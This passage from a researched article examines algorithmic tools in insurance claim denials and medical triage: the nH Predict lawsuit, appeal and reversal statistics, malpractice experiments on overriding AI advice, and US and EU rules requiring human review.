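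If the minutes are right, the model helped the company catch requests that did not meet its criteria. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the cases. But the test shows that denials can rise with a tool designed to automate only approvals.

Another UnitedHealthcare group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to recheck doubtful denials before sending them, or to identify patients unlikely to appeal. The staff report does not show which use the company intended.

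Documents from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, show how a company's view of errors affects its choice of model. CVS tested a version built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests the company wanted to deny. Staff called these "Mistake" approvals, though patients might disagree, and they were ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions.

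The investigation does not prove that software caused UnitedHealthcare's denials to rise. naviHealth took over more of the reviews during the same years, and the pandemic disrupted hospital care and the rules for admission to nursing facilities. The investigators wrote that the figures are troubling whether they reflect "predictive technology or human discretion". They were concerned that nurses and doctors might feel pressure to approve whatever an algorithm recommended, but they did not measure how often this happened.

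All three insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that people made every final denial. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators from the subcommittee (2026) wrote that employees "may have been pressured" to follow a machine's recommendations. They asked the company for its policies on protecting clinicians from such influence.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

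The main lawsuit over the tool began in November 2023 and had not reached trial by August 2026. A judge dismissed several claims but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract with them. The company had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The central question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, which a court could answer without deciding whether the tool's forecasts were accurate.

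In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI board supervised it (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The *Order* also covers documents, back to November 2017, about the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. These could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the forecast. UnitedHealth does not have to provide the tool's source code, rules or underlying data, so the documents may show much more about pressure on staff than about the tool's accuracy.

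The judge postponed ruling on whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage at all. The patients also want to represent everyone in the same position, and in May the court gave them until September to submit expert evidence for that request. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the patients' claim that they had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

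### Few appeals and many reversals

Critics of these tools often cite a figure of 90%. Monahan (2026) notes in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that it comes from lawsuits in which patients allege that insurers reverse 90% of some algorithms' denials on appeal. Because few patients appeal, the figure doesn't show that 90% of all these denials are wrong.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest figures for the whole programme. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, of which about 3.6 million never led to an appeal. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined post-acute requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The table combines both sets of figures, with the details for each type of facility from KFF's *Medicare Advantage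 Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026):

| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

For 2025, insurers had to publish some figures themselves. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices* (2026) found that six of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than the 2024 figures, so the lower reversal rate may not reflect a real change. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

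To see why a reversal rate can mislead, take 1,000 denials of admission to a skilled nursing facility. At the rates in the table, patients appeal 180 of them and insurers reverse 171. Nobody re-examines the other 820. Two very different situations could produce these figures. (The totals of 300 and 900 are invented, and the example assumes that appeals always reach the right answer.)

| | 300 denials were wrong | 900 denials were wrong |
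|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials that patients appealed | 171 of 300 | 171 of 900 |
| Correct denials that patients appealed | 9 of 700 | 9 of 100 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 95% | 95% |
| Error rate for all denials | 30% | 90% |

In the first situation, most patients with a good case appeal, and hardly anyone else does. In the second, most patients with a good case are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. The appeal figures fit both situations equally well, and would fit any error rate from 17% (if all 820 unexamined denials were correct) to 99% (if all were wrong).

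Even the 17% is not a firm minimum, because insurers may reverse a denial that was reasonable when they made it. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor supplied later. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there can hurt the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that gets few appeals may therefore find it easier to reverse a denial than to defend it. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A rate that high suggests either very poor first decisions or a policy of conceding almost every appeal.

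A random sample of denials avoids these problems. In HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts examined 247 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Given the sample size, the true share could be from about 9% to 18%.

In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed. That is about 60 reversals for every 1,000 denials. The audit suggests that about 130 of every 1,000 denials were wrong, so most seem to have been defensible under Medicare's rules. But even if every reversal corrected an error, about 70 wrong denials per 1,000 would have stood.

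The audit covered all kinds of care and did not separate out decisions that involved software. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers nursing facilities, is more relevant to nH Predict but does not test it. It found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests to enter a facility, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The disputed forecasts, however, mainly concern when a stay should end. The senators have asked UnitedHealthcare for separate figures on notices that end coverage during a stay.

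A reversal also doesn't undo all the harm. KFF reports that denials delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

### The case for automation

Insurers have good reasons to automate some of this work, especially approvals. In 2025 the median Medicare Advantage decision took about one day for an ordinary request and half a day for an urgent one, although the law allowed 14 days and 72 hours. KFF attributes this speed at least partly to technology. If software can recognise a request that clearly meets the rules, the patient gains nothing by waiting for a person to confirm it. Some patients still face long waits, however. In a KFF poll in July 2025, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care or medication in the past two years.

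Insurers also argue that checks on post-acute care prevent waste. Their trade group, AHIP, told Snowbeck's newspaper that an earlier government study had found that $5.7 billion paid to rehabilitation facilities in 2013 was unnecessary. The Senate staff report itself cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than other Medicare patients and did as well or better afterwards, so a lower admission rate is not proof of harm. In reply to the 2022 audit, AHIP stressed that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018 (ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022)).

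Another advantage of software is consistency. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) how an insurance company asked its adjusters to value the same claims independently. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43% of their average. If one valued a claim at $8,000, another might well say $12,400. Software given the same inputs would produce the same figure each time. But it can also be consistently wrong, as PxDx would have been for any patient whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test for a good reason that was not on the list.

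### Medicare's own pilot

The US government is now testing similar technology in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorization. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers selected services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, some pain procedures and implanted nerve stimulators. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must make any decision not to approve one.

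The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on care it considers wasteful, which gives them a financial reason to deny requests, although a doctor or hospital can resubmit a denied request. The agency that runs Medicare does not appear to have published an evaluation yet, so it is too early to say whether the clinicians correct the software or mostly confirm its findings.

When figures from the pilot appear, traditional Medicare's earlier prior authorization decisions will be a better comparison than those of private insurers. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, three times the Medicare Advantage rate, because it reviews only a few services that are prone to misuse. A denial rate of 20% in the pilot would therefore not, by itself, show that AI had made reviewers stricter. In 2022, the last year with comparable data, traditional Medicare reversed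 28.7% of the denials that people appealed.

### Cars, homes and injuries at work

Property and car insurers use similar tools, but outsiders know even less about how their staff respond to them. Hilton reports that in the state regulators' surveys, 88% of car insurers were using AI or machine learning or planned to use or explore it, and 70% of home insurers were using it or interested in it.

Automatic payment suits small, routine claims, such as those for a cracked windscreen. No adjuster sees these claims, so nobody can override the result. The insurer loses a little money if the payment is too high, but a customer who is paid too little has to notice and complain.

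For larger car repairs, the driver may send photographs, which an image model uses to list the damaged parts and estimate the cost. An adjuster can usually change the estimate. The best reason to change it is often something the photographs could not show, such as a bent frame that a mechanic finds after removing the bumper. Such outside information is easy to verify.

However, adjusters can typically settle claims only up to a certain amount without a supervisor's approval. An adjuster who wants to pay more than the software recommends may therefore need that approval, while accepting the recommendation takes no extra work.

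For decades, insurers have used a program called Colossus to recommend settlement ranges for pain and suffering in injury claims, based on the injuries and treatments that an adjuster enters. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay state regulators $10 million after they examined how it used the program. The regulators criticised Allstate's inconsistent management of the software but did not find that it had systematically underpaid claimants. Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus.

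Fraud scores flag claims for investigation rather than recommending an amount to pay. An investigation can delay payment for weeks. An adjuster who knows the customer's circumstances may be able to explain an odd pattern, such as two water leaks in a year in a house with old pipes. Because fraud usually stays hidden in claims that nobody investigates, the insurer can't easily tell whether adjusters were right to dismiss a flag.

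Such flags may also affect some customers more than others. In 2022 Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that its automated screening subjected their claims to more questions and longer delays than those of white homeowners. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case continue in 2023. The plaintiffs would have to prove that these differences exist and show how much came from the software and how much from adjusters. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* summarises lawyers' advice that policyholders demand insurers' training data in court, so future cases may reveal more.

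In workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, insurers use models to predict which claims will become long and expensive, so that they can give those claims to an experienced adjuster or a nurse early. An adjuster might learn by telephone that the employer has no light duties to offer. She would then have good reason to raise the claim's priority, because a long absence is more likely than the injury alone would suggest. But no published study seems to have measured whether adjusters make such changes accurately.

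### The nearest experiment comes from lending

The closest field experiment involved lenders deciding how much credit to give. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta randomly gave some lenders a slider for adjusting a credit model's recommendation, while others used the model without it. Lenders who made larger adjustments went on to have better lending results than those without the slider, which suggests that they had useful information about borrowers that the model lacked.

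The researchers randomly assigned access to the slider, but each lender chose how far to move it. Lenders who made large adjustments may have been more skilled or better informed than those who made small ones, so the result doesn't show that everyone should adjust the model more.

Claims reviewers may also have less incentive than lenders to use their discretion well. A lender who gives too much credit usually finds out, because the borrower fails to pay and the lender loses money. A reviewer who wrongly ends a rehabilitation stay may never hear what happened to the patient, and the insurer's accounts will show a saving.

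## Liability, workload and legal duties to review

Claims reviewers seldom learn how their decisions turned out, but a doctor who wrongly overrides a tool may have to defend that decision in court. The test in US malpractice law is roughly whether a reasonable doctor could have acted the same way, and juries apply it in cases that go to trial. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so researchers have few verdicts involving AI to study. Instead, they ask members of the public to judge invented cases.

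### How mock jurors judge a rejected recommendation

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment run in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and her doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. She came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 ratings after excluding people who had misunderstood the story.

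Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints. A higher rating means that the doctor is less likely to be liable:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
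|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

All three groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept a tool's recommendation when it is for standard care. When the tool recommends something unusual, accepting and rejecting it carry about the same risk of blame, so the doctor is freer to use her own judgement.

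Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in the first experiment to 0.71 in the second. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but participants in the second experiment also answered a differently worded question and were told to imagine themselves as jurors. Neither experiment included opposing expert witnesses, who might explain to a real jury why a doctor had good reason to disagree with the advice.

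The ratings also apply only to cases in which the patient has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the tool's advice would injure the patient may still lower her legal risk by rejecting it, because a patient who isn't injured usually has no grounds to sue. In triage, this makes upward overrides legally safer than downward ones. A nurse who raises a patient from level 3 to level 2 is unlikely to harm that patient, although someone else may wait longer. If she lowers a patient from level 2 to level 3 and the patient collapses, a lawyer can show the jury the recommendation she rejected.

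### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University studied this situation in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
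|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with the error rate for its "normal" results | 34% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found it, with the error rate for its alerts | 49% |

A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert is thus in a worse legal position than one who had no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken "normal" result gave little protection by itself, since the difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance. The pattern was similar for lung cancer, where 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and 64% did when the AI had missed it too.

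Telling jurors the AI's error rates made a large difference. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the percentages made them "more radiologist friendly". A juror who knows that many alerts are false can see why a careful doctor might dismiss one. A hospital that measures and records its tool's error rates therefore makes it safer for staff to disagree with the tool.

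In the team's next experiment, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient, who had a suspected stroke, then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the alert.

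This result gives doctors a legal reason to form their own opinion before they see the tool's, which some researchers recommend for medical reasons. But the radiologist in the second version also looked twice, so jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort rather than the independent opinion. The second reading takes time, which a hospital that bought the software to speed up reading may not provide.

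Together these experiments suggest that fear of lawsuits pushes radiologists to accept alerts. A patient may sue over a missed bleed but will rarely sue over an unnecessary extra scan, so the legal risk of an error need not match the harm it causes. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State. Baird added that this caution leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients.

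### Fear of blame

Clinicians worry about these risks, though surveys do not show how much the worry changes what they do. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the AI's. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected the psychiatrist to be blamed even if the machine made the mistake.

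Radiologists disagree about who would be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcome. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a rejected alert remains available as evidence.

*Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised accountability for a misdiagnosis as a concern, though the share ranged from 12% to 85% between surveys. In the survey where 85% raised it, 28% of respondents were familiar with AI, while in another survey from the same country, 19% raised it and 77% were familiar with AI. Experience with the tools may reduce this concern, but two small surveys are not enough to establish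 that.

Employers can also punish an override. In 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who had received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She thought the alert was wrong because leukaemia, like infection, can raise the white blood cell count. Hospital rules let her override it with a doctor's approval, but she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

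The newspaper also cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals. In it, 24% said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it. The union's members may not be typical, but the answers suggest that some nurses who appear to agree with a tool have no practical way to override it.

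### The easier option

A heavy workload makes people more likely to choose whatever takes the least effort, whether that means following the software or overriding it. A busy nurse has an incentive to accept a recommendation that is already filled in if changing it requires a written explanation, but also to dismiss an alert that interrupts her if that takes only one click.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians and reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one the software displayed during a visit. Patients who prompt many reminders tend to have more complicated illnesses, so some of the drop may come from clinicians setting sensible priorities rather than from fatigue.

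A trial by Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of making overrides harder. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to an ordinary system or to one with an alert that was almost impossible to bypass. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered a common antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% of such orders in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

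The alert prevented many bad overrides and some good ones. It concerned prescriptions rather than triage, but the result applies to any rule that makes overrides harder. Requiring a written reason or a supervisor's signature would probably have a similar, smaller effect. Such a requirement is therefore most useful where the tool is very accurate and overrides are usually wrong, as with the Swedish dispatch tool's red recommendations.

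Productivity targets can discourage reviewers from overriding a recommendation, even when doing so is easy. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who said her managers had pressed her to review cases too quickly. Nurses prepared the cases and recommended a decision, and Day said she found mistakes when she read the files closely. A company dashboard from early 2022 ranked doctors by productivity and listed about four minutes as the time for a prior authorization. Cigna told the reporters that it expects thorough, independent reviews and does not let doctors rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations.

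Day checked nurses' recommendations, but people who review software's recommendations have the same incentive to approve them. Approving a recommendation may take one minute, and finding a reason to reject it may take 15. A reviewer who must average four minutes can do few of the longer reviews, whatever the company's written policy on independent judgement.

### What insurers' reviewers must do

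US law deals with this problem mainly by requiring a qualified person to make or approve certain denials. The rules for Medicare Advantage, which took effect in 2024, were an early model. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that an insurer may not use software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and that a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Under the government's 2024 guidance, an insurer may use a predicted length of stay, such as one from nH Predict, to help with a decision, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

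California followed with SB 1120, which Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, say its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Since January 2025, AI in that state may help with a review but may not itself decide whether care is medically necessary. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven more states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, in addition to earlier laws in Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland. The table compares some of these rules, with details from National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026):

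| Rule and start date | Who must review a denial | What the law requires of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | A health professional with relevant expertise | Consider the patient's individual circumstances |
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | A physician or other qualified professional | Consider the treating doctor's request, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
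| Washington SB 5395, June 2026 | A physician or other licensed professional | Consider the same three things as in California |
| Iowa HF 2635, July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Give written reasons; AI may not be the sole basis |
| Georgia SB 444, January 2027 | A review team that includes a clinical peer | AI may not supersede the peer's judgement |
| Utah SB 319, January 2027 | The person making the denial | Use independent medical judgement; do not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

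Several of these laws guarantee the reviewer information. Washington's is among the most specific, since a reviewer who reads only the software's summary would not meet it. Georgia's and Utah's come closest to guaranteeing the reviewer authority to disagree with the software. But none of the six rules appears to set a minimum review time, limit how many cases one person may decide in a day, or forbid a company from penalising reviewers who disagree with its software too often.

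Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes a similar criticism in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Most of the bills he has seen require a person to sign off on the AI's decision without specifying how much review is enough, and over time people tend to approve whatever the computer suggests. A doctor who signs denials in batches, as Cigna's did under PxDx, might meet a rule that requires only a human decision, but would find it much harder to meet Washington's rule in 1.2 seconds.

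Most of the state laws also cover only denials based on medical necessity. KFF notes that the duty to use a clinical reviewer may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the policy excludes the treatment. An Illinois law that starts in 2028 will extend human review to downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed.

Washington will also require insurers to report each year what share of their prior authorization denials were made with AI's help. This will show how widely insurers use the software, but not whether reviewers correct it. To learn that, a regulator would need to know how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendation to deny and how often they were right to reject it.

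### Homes, cars and a better record of decisions

Property and car insurers face fewer specific rules. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the state regulators' association. The bulletin tells insurers of all kinds to control the risks of their AI and to expect questions about it, but it does not give every claimant a right to have a person review a denial.

A New Jersey bill, A5494, would go further by prohibiting insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a homeowner, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). A person would have to make that decision. The bill would not obviously help a driver whose insurer pays too little based on an automatic estimate, because the insurer has not denied that claim.

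A more detailed Florida Senate bill, *CS for SB 794* (2025), would have required insurers to record who made each denial, the date and time, and the basis for it, including any information from an AI system. The bill did not become law. Such records would let an auditor see if one person had denied 50 claims in a minute. They would also preserve the software's recommendation, which is missing from most claims files that outsiders have been able to study.

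### Employer plans beyond the states' reach

The state laws do not protect most Americans who get health insurance through a private employer. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds and hire an insurer only to process them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law from 1974, generally exempts these self-insured plans from state insurance rules.

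For example, two patients in Washington might have cards from the same insurer and receive denials recommended by the same software. If the insurer pays for the first patient's care, state law requires a licensed professional to review her history. The law probably does not apply to the second patient if that patient's employer pays for the care.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review. Its regulations protect patients on appeal more than many critics of automated denials acknowledge. A different person must decide the appeal, without deferring to the first decision, and must consult a suitable health professional if the question is medical. Patients therefore have what amounts to a right to an independent review, but only if they appeal. KFF notes that the Labor Department has not yet explained what "full and fair" means when an insurer uses AI. The department did sue a large claims administrator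 that it accused of denying claims in bulk without individual review, and the settlement compensated patients.

Monahan also stresses how little patients can recover under ERISA. A patient who wins generally gets the benefit the plan should have paid, but no compensation for the harm the delay caused. An employer plan that wrongly refuses care therefore usually risks little more than having to pay for it later, whereas a hospital doctor who wrongly rejects an alert may face a large malpractice claim.

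The federal government may also try to remove some of the state rules. An executive order in December 2025 called for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force for this in January. Carmel Shachar, a health law scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that a legal challenge to the order would probably succeed, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress.

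### Rules for the tools themselves

In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration uses doctors' ability to review a software recommendation as a test of whether the software is a medical device that the agency should regulate. The guidance does not cover how doctors should review the recommendation.

Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software can be exempt from device regulation only if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The manufacturer should explain in plain language which data the tool uses, how well it performed in tests, and what is missing or unexpected in a patient's record. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. For example, the agency would not regulate a tool that predicts a patient's future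 risk of heart trouble from a few routine facts, but would regulate it if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

Most emergency triage tools would probably fail as well. Their manufacturers would then have to meet the rules for medical devices, but nurses would get no extra time and no new right to disagree. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not defined which decisions count as time-critical.

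The agency justifies this rule by arguing that urgency makes automation bias worse. In Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), lawyers object that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Later experiments with planted errors provide much better evidence that doctors follow bad advice, but less evidence about urgency, because most did not vary the time available. Swedish dispatchers, who worked quickly, still overrode about a fifth of recommendations.

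The European Union's AI Act describes in the most detail what a human overseer needs. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that prioritises emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires the hospital or ambulance service to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

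The Act guarantees reviewers information and authority but sets no minimum time for review, although a nurse with ten seconds per patient could argue that she lacks the necessary support. Its list covers the pricing of health and life insurance but does not mention the handling of private insurance claims.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

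### Can people do the oversight that the law asks for?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that many such laws wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from various countries. They typically allow a government body to use a risky tool if a person oversees it. But research shows that people who work with algorithms often cannot tell good advice from bad, and that explanations do not reliably help. If so, the oversight meant to make these tools acceptable does not work.

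Green thinks such a rule can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty tool look safe and helps it win approval. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the tool's mistakes on the nurse or caseworker who was supposed to catch them, although neither gave her the means to do so. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public would then have a chance to reject the tool.

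Much of the evidence from medicine and insurance supports the first part of this argument. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors, and dispatchers gave up good and bad overrides at about the same rate. A Cigna doctor signing off on a batch of insurance denials fits Green's description of empty oversight almost exactly, even though Cigna is a private company.

The best reply is that these failures come largely from poor review conditions, and that people can oversee a tool well under better ones. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania noticed faulty scores because they could look up the correct family history. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her judgement, and the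 right intentions for the role. Even if the law gives a reviewer the power and the access, she may lack the self-control and the right intentions when she is tired and has a denial target to meet.

An insurer or hospital can also test whether its reviewers meet these conditions. Each month it could take a random sample of decisions, both those that followed the tool and those that did not, and give them to experts who have the full file and enough time but cannot see the tool's recommendation. The US health department's inspector general has audited Medicare Advantage denials in much the same way. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into baggage scans to check that screeners are paying attention. An insurer could likewise insert some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many its reviewers catch.

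Such audits would answer much of Green's objection, because an organisation that failed them could no longer present human review as a safeguard. But they cost money, and few of the laws described above require them. Washington and California make insurers' tools subject to inspection and periodic review for accuracy, but these rules check the software more than the people who review its output.

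Even good reviewers would miss some errors. Nobody reading one patient's chart could have noticed that an algorithm was predicting cost instead of illness. In a forthcoming article that Monahan reviews, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva therefore proposes that states regulate coverage algorithms as products. The vendor would have to validate an algorithm before selling it and monitor its results afterwards, much as the maker of a high-risk medical device does. Oliva argues that because these duties would fall on the vendor rather than the health plan, they could apply even to software used by self-insured employers. She acknowledges that courts might decide ERISA blocks them there too.

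## When a clinician or claims reviewer should depart from the recommendation

The table lists the best reasons for a nurse or claims reviewer to depart from a tool's recommendation, and how well the evidence supports each. "Tested" means researchers have measured how well people do when they depart from a tool for that reason or a very similar one. "Inferred" means the reason follows from evidence about something related, such as the errors tools make. "Argued" means it rests on reasoning alone.

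| Reason to depart | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows a specific fact that the tool did not receive | A caller with a fever is alone and too weak to reach the door | Inferred: doctors often have useful facts that a tool lacks |
| An input is wrong | The blood pressure cuff was too small for the patient's arm | Tested in child welfare, where screeners departed more often from miscalculated scores |
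| The case is unlike those in the tool's tests | A transplant patient takes drugs that can prevent a fever | Inferred from tools that did worse in new hospitals |
| The tool predicts something other than what the decision requires | A model of hospital admissions ranks a severe allergic reaction low | Inferred from the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness |
| The tool is unsure, and one error would be much worse than the other | Two callers have nearly equal scores, and one may be having a stroke | Partly tested: overriding low-confidence dispatch recommendations cost little accuracy. The weighing of harms is argued |

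A fact justifies an override only if it is relevant to the decision and missing from the tool's inputs. If the inputs already include a patient's diabetes, a nurse who raises his priority because he is diabetic is counting the diabetes twice. The inputs may omit his three-hour drive to the hospital, but the drive doesn't affect how long he can safely wait.

When an input is wrong, it is usually best to correct it and rerun the tool. If a nurse retakes the blood pressure with a larger cuff and the recommendation stays the same, she no longer has a reason to override it. A claims reviewer who finds that a clerk entered the code for the wrong operation can also correct the code and rerun the tool.

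An unusual case is a reason to trust the recommendation less, but not to assume that it is too low. The nurse knows that the tool is likely to underestimate the transplant patient's urgency, because a normal temperature is less reassuring than usual in that patient. If a patient has a rare metabolic disease, she may not know which way the tool is likely to err, and should rely on her own examination or ask a specialist.

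### Weak reasons

A general feeling that the tool is wrong is a poor reason to override it. When Swedish dispatchers disagreed with their tool without decisive outside information, the tool was right more often than they were.

Irritation with the tool is also a weak reason to override its recommendation, although this claim rests on argument rather than testing. A nurse who has dismissed five false alerts in an hour has learned something about how often the tool raises false alarms, but very little about the patient who triggers the sixth alert.

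A label such as "frequent visitor" can mislead people as well as software. It may be a good reason for a nurse to open the patient's record, which might show that he was in intensive care last month, but it is not by itself a reason to lower his priority.

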